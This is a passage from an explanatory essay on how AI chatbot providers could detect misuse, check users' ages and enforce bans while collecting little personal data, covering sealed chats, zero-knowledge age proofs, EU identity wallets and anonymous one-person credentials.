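People could also use sealed chats to hide misuse. To address this, Christakis suggests that the health section refuse unrelated requests and run limited automated checks, with human review only after a serious alert. These limits would probably stop someone from getting ransomware in a health chat, but they would work less well against slow or distributed misuse. Someone who asked about toxins over several weeks might stay on topic, and if the provider deleted each chat quickly, its software would have no earlier chats to compare.

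Part of the answer may be to keep the history where the provider's staff can't read it and have software search it for patterns, as in the systems OpenAI and Anthropic designed for businesses. Anthropic's version has been in public beta since November 2026. Its alerts contain neither prompts nor responses, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). A consumer version could store 30 days of chats the same way and release only an alert.

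A bank's security team can investigate an alert about an employee, but on a personal account only the suspect can open the chat. The provider could ban the user based on the alert alone and let them unseal the chat to appeal, much as OpenAI lets business customers share theirs. If the alert concerns a threat to someone's life, waiting for the suspect's permission makes no sense, so the system would have to unseal the chat itself. Since real attackers are so rare, most of the chats it unsealed would belong to harmless people. Sealed Mode's privacy would therefore depend heavily on the threshold for an alert.

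### Checking age on the user's own device

A phone can estimate its user's age from a selfie and send the service only the result. When Discord announced new age checks in February 2026, it told users that the video selfies used to estimate age would never leave their devices. This design leaves no central collection of faces for hackers to steal. Outside researchers can partly test such a promise by examining what the app sends over the network.

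The user controls the phone, however, and might alter the app so that it always reports an adult. To prevent this, the service can ask the phone's maker to vouch that the app is genuine, but this may exclude people with old or modified phones. Processing the selfie on the phone also doesn't make the age estimate more accurate, so many 19-year-olds would still need stronger proof.

An operating system can also send apps the user's age bracket, as California's AB 1043 will require. The user has to trust Apple, Google or another operating system maker with their age, and the app's developer has to rely on whoever typed it in to have been truthful.

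Even a bracket can reveal a user's date of birth, because an app that receives the signal every day can see when the user moves into the adult bracket. Limiting how often apps can request the signal would make the date less precise. Every app that receives the signal also learns which of its users are children, and a dishonest developer could exploit this.

### Proving "over 18" without showing a birthday

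A cryptographic age proof can be as reliable as a passport check and reveal far less. It relies on a digital signature, a code that only the signer can produce but anyone can check. Suppose that Ana, who is 34, wants to use the adult version of a chatbot:

1. Ana goes to an issuer that can confirm her date of birth, such as a government office or a bank.
2. Her phone creates a secret key, which stays in a secure chip, and a matching public key, which it sends to the issuer.
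3. The issuer signs a digital credential containing her name, her date of birth, the statement "over 18" and her public key. Ana's phone stores it.
4. When Ana asks for the adult version, the chatbot service sends her phone a random number.
5. The phone computes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In this case, the proof shows that the phone holds a credential signed by the issuer, that the credential contains "over 18", and that the phone has the matching secret key. The calculation includes the random number, so nobody can reuse the proof later.
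6. The service checks the proof against the issuer's public key and unlocks the adult version.

The service learns only a yes or no about Ana's age. It usually also learns who the issuer is, which may reveal her country. The issuer takes no part in the last three steps, so it doesn't find out that she uses a chatbot. The service has to trust the issuer to check ages properly, and Ana has to trust the app on her phone.

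#### Linkability, device binding and exclusion

Many digital credentials use a simpler method, selective disclosure. The issuer scrambles each field separately and signs the scrambled list, and Ana unscrambles only the field she wants to show. The service doesn't see her name, but it sees the signature. If Ana uses the same credential elsewhere, the two services can compare signatures and discover that they share a customer, a problem called linkability. The issuer can reduce it by giving her a batch of single-use credentials, but it might still recognise one that a service sent back. A well-designed zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems because it never reveals the signature.

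The proof keeps Ana's birthday and documents out of the chatbot company's records, but the company can still recognise her by her email address, payment card or IP address.

The secret key ties the credential to Ana's phone, which engineers call device binding. It stops her from posting a copy online for teenagers to use, but not from lending someone the phone. She could also set up a service that answers age checks for strangers. Strong privacy makes this harder to detect, because each proof looks unrelated to the last. Limiting how many proofs a phone can produce in a day would help, though it might occasionally block an honest user.

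Some people could not use the system. Those without identity documents may be unable to get a credential, and those without a recent smartphone may have nowhere to keep one. A service can offer another method, but if that method is a passport upload or a face scan, these people will have to give up more data than those who can use a credential.

### The EU's age app and digital wallets

The EU is developing an age-verification app and digital identity wallets, which will also hold documents such as driving licences and education records. The European Commission published a first version of the app's design in July 2025 and chose Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain to test it. The aim is to let people prove they are over 18 without giving a site any other personal details.

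The wallets could become important for chatbots. Burt (2026) reports in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* that the Commission's proposed EU KIDS Act would extend age checks to AI services and make the wallets the long-term way to carry them out. But a Latvian official said that practically no member state would meet the 24 December 2026 deadline for introducing the wallets. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) adds that the Commission was still working on the certification requirements in early December.

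Reviery's *None of the EU wallet’s eighteen ID fields says you’re over 18* (2026) reports that the official list of identity fields in the wallets includes a date of birth but no "over 18" field. An earlier rulebook included age fields, but its editors removed them in September 2025 to match an EU regulation. A site that relies on this data can receive a user's date of birth without their name, but it gets the full date.

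The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, by contrast, say that a wallet may share only the fact that someone is over a given age. This requires either a separate age credential or a zero-knowledge proof calculated from the date of birth. AI companies would also have to accept such proofs, but Anthropic's identity check does not currently take digital IDs.

### One person, one account, no name

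Copying campaigns like Alibaba's often rely on networks of fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). To break up such a network, Anthropic has to know that thousands of accounts belong to a few people, but it doesn't need their names. Similarly, to enforce its rule that each person may verify only one API organisation, OpenAI has to know whether the same person has already verified another one, but it doesn't need that person's name.

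An anonymous credential can show that a user is one distinct person. The issuer checks that each applicant is real and has not already enrolled, then signs a credential tied to a secret number on the applicant's phone. When the person joins a service, the phone calculates a code:

code = f(secret number, name of the service)

The function f always gives the same code for the same inputs, but nobody can work out the secret number from the code. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the phone calculated the code correctly from a properly signed credential. If Ana opens two Claude accounts, both produce the same code. Her ChatGPT account produces a different one, so Anthropic and OpenAI can't use the codes to match her accounts.

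A ban would apply to the code, so if Anthropic banned Ana and she came back with a new email address, her phone would produce the same banned code. If OpenAI had required such a credential for ChatGPT, it could have recognised Jesse Van Rootselaar's second account when she opened it, instead of after the police released her name. But it would have had to require one from every user, or at least from everyone opening a new account.

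The ban holds only if people can't get a second secret number. When someone loses a phone, the issuer has to restore the old number or cancel it in a way that carries the ban over to the new one. If there are several issuers, they need a way to stop people from enrolling with more than one. Criminals can also rent or steal other people's credentials, just as they now use other people's accounts. Because the ban is so hard to escape, a mistaken one does more damage, so the company needs a good appeals process and should let most bans expire.

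World, a project that Altman co-founded, already issues credentials of this general kind, mainly to people who let a device scan their irises. A credential that is anonymous in use can therefore still require a very intrusive check at enrolment. A government could issue credentials using records it already holds, but people who fear their government might not want it to decide who can use a chatbot.

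#### Vetted professionals

A similar credential could show that someone is a licensed doctor or works at an approved laboratory. The professional body or employer would sign it, and the AI company would learn the person's qualification but not their name. If the system let the issuer match a user's code to their identity, the company could report misuse of a sensitive tool by sending the issuer the code and the evidence. Users would then be accountable, but they would have to trust the issuer not to identify them without good reason.

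This would suit medicine better than cybersecurity, where many capable researchers are freelancers and no single body licenses them. A very specific qualification can also identify the person who holds it. If a country has only three toxicologists with a particular licence, proof of that licence is almost as revealing as a name.

#### Which aims need a name?

The table shows the least a company needs to know for each aim, assuming that suitable credentials are available.

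| Aim | What the company needs to know | Is a name necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmful request | What the user asked | No |
| Detect misuse spread over weeks | Which requests belong together | No |
| Keep children away from adult features | Whether the user is over the age limit | No |
| Keep out a banned user | Whether the same person has returned | No |
| Reserve sensitive tools for professionals | Whether the user has the qualification | No, unless someone has to investigate abuse |
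| Restrict a model by nationality | The user's nationality | No |
| Screen users against sanctions lists | Name, date of birth and country | Yes |
| Report an imminent threat to the police | Who or where the user is | Usually, but only for that user |

Reporting threats doesn't justify collecting everyone's passport in advance, because a company often has an email address, payment details or an IP address that the police can use to find someone. It needs to disclose these details only in the rare cases it reports. Sanctions screening is the only aim in the table that requires the names of many harmless users.

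### Remedies that need little new technology

Companies can reduce what they hold now, without waiting for wallets or sealed chips. The most direct step is to keep records for less time, so that a thief can take fewer of them. Some purposes also need less detail than companies now keep. If Anthropic keeps safety scores for seven years to check whether its classifiers are firing more often, as Christakis suggests, monthly totals would probably be enough, without a score for each person's chat.

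Storing flagged chats separately would help prevent them from also being used for training and advertising. A company could keep them in a database that the teams doing that work can't open, with a fixed deletion date for each record. It could also remove names and contact details before reviewers see the text, though such masking mainly protects against casual snooping. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download and run to mask personal information.

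Christakis recommends telling users, where feasible, when a conversation goes to human review, or giving them a log of the kinds of access that have occurred. Anthropic already offers eligible organisations access logs and lets them manage their own encryption keys. A notice would let a novelist correct a misunderstanding before it led to a ban. But a notice could also warn someone planning an attack, so the company would need to delay it in cases it refers to the police. There is little reason for secrecy in ordinary cases that a reviewer closes without action.

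Independent audits could test whether companies keep these promises. Christakis considers several models for overseeing Sealed Mode. A provider's own declaration would be the quickest but the hardest to verify. An industry standard would take time to develop. Certification by a regulator would be the most credible but might not keep up with product changes. The Imperial test of Anthropic's summaries shows that a company can let outsiders look for privacy failures, but an auditor of misuse monitoring would need much deeper access, for example to create test accounts, delete their chats and check whether any copies remained after the deadline.

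Companies could also publish how many conversations their software flags, how many a person reads and how many they refer to the police, broken down by country. OpenAI publishes a quarterly total of referrals, but the number that turned out to be false alarms would be more useful. To count those, companies would need the police to tell them what they found. Figures for small countries might need to be combined so that they didn't identify anyone. Companies could collect these numbers without gathering any new information about users who were never flagged.
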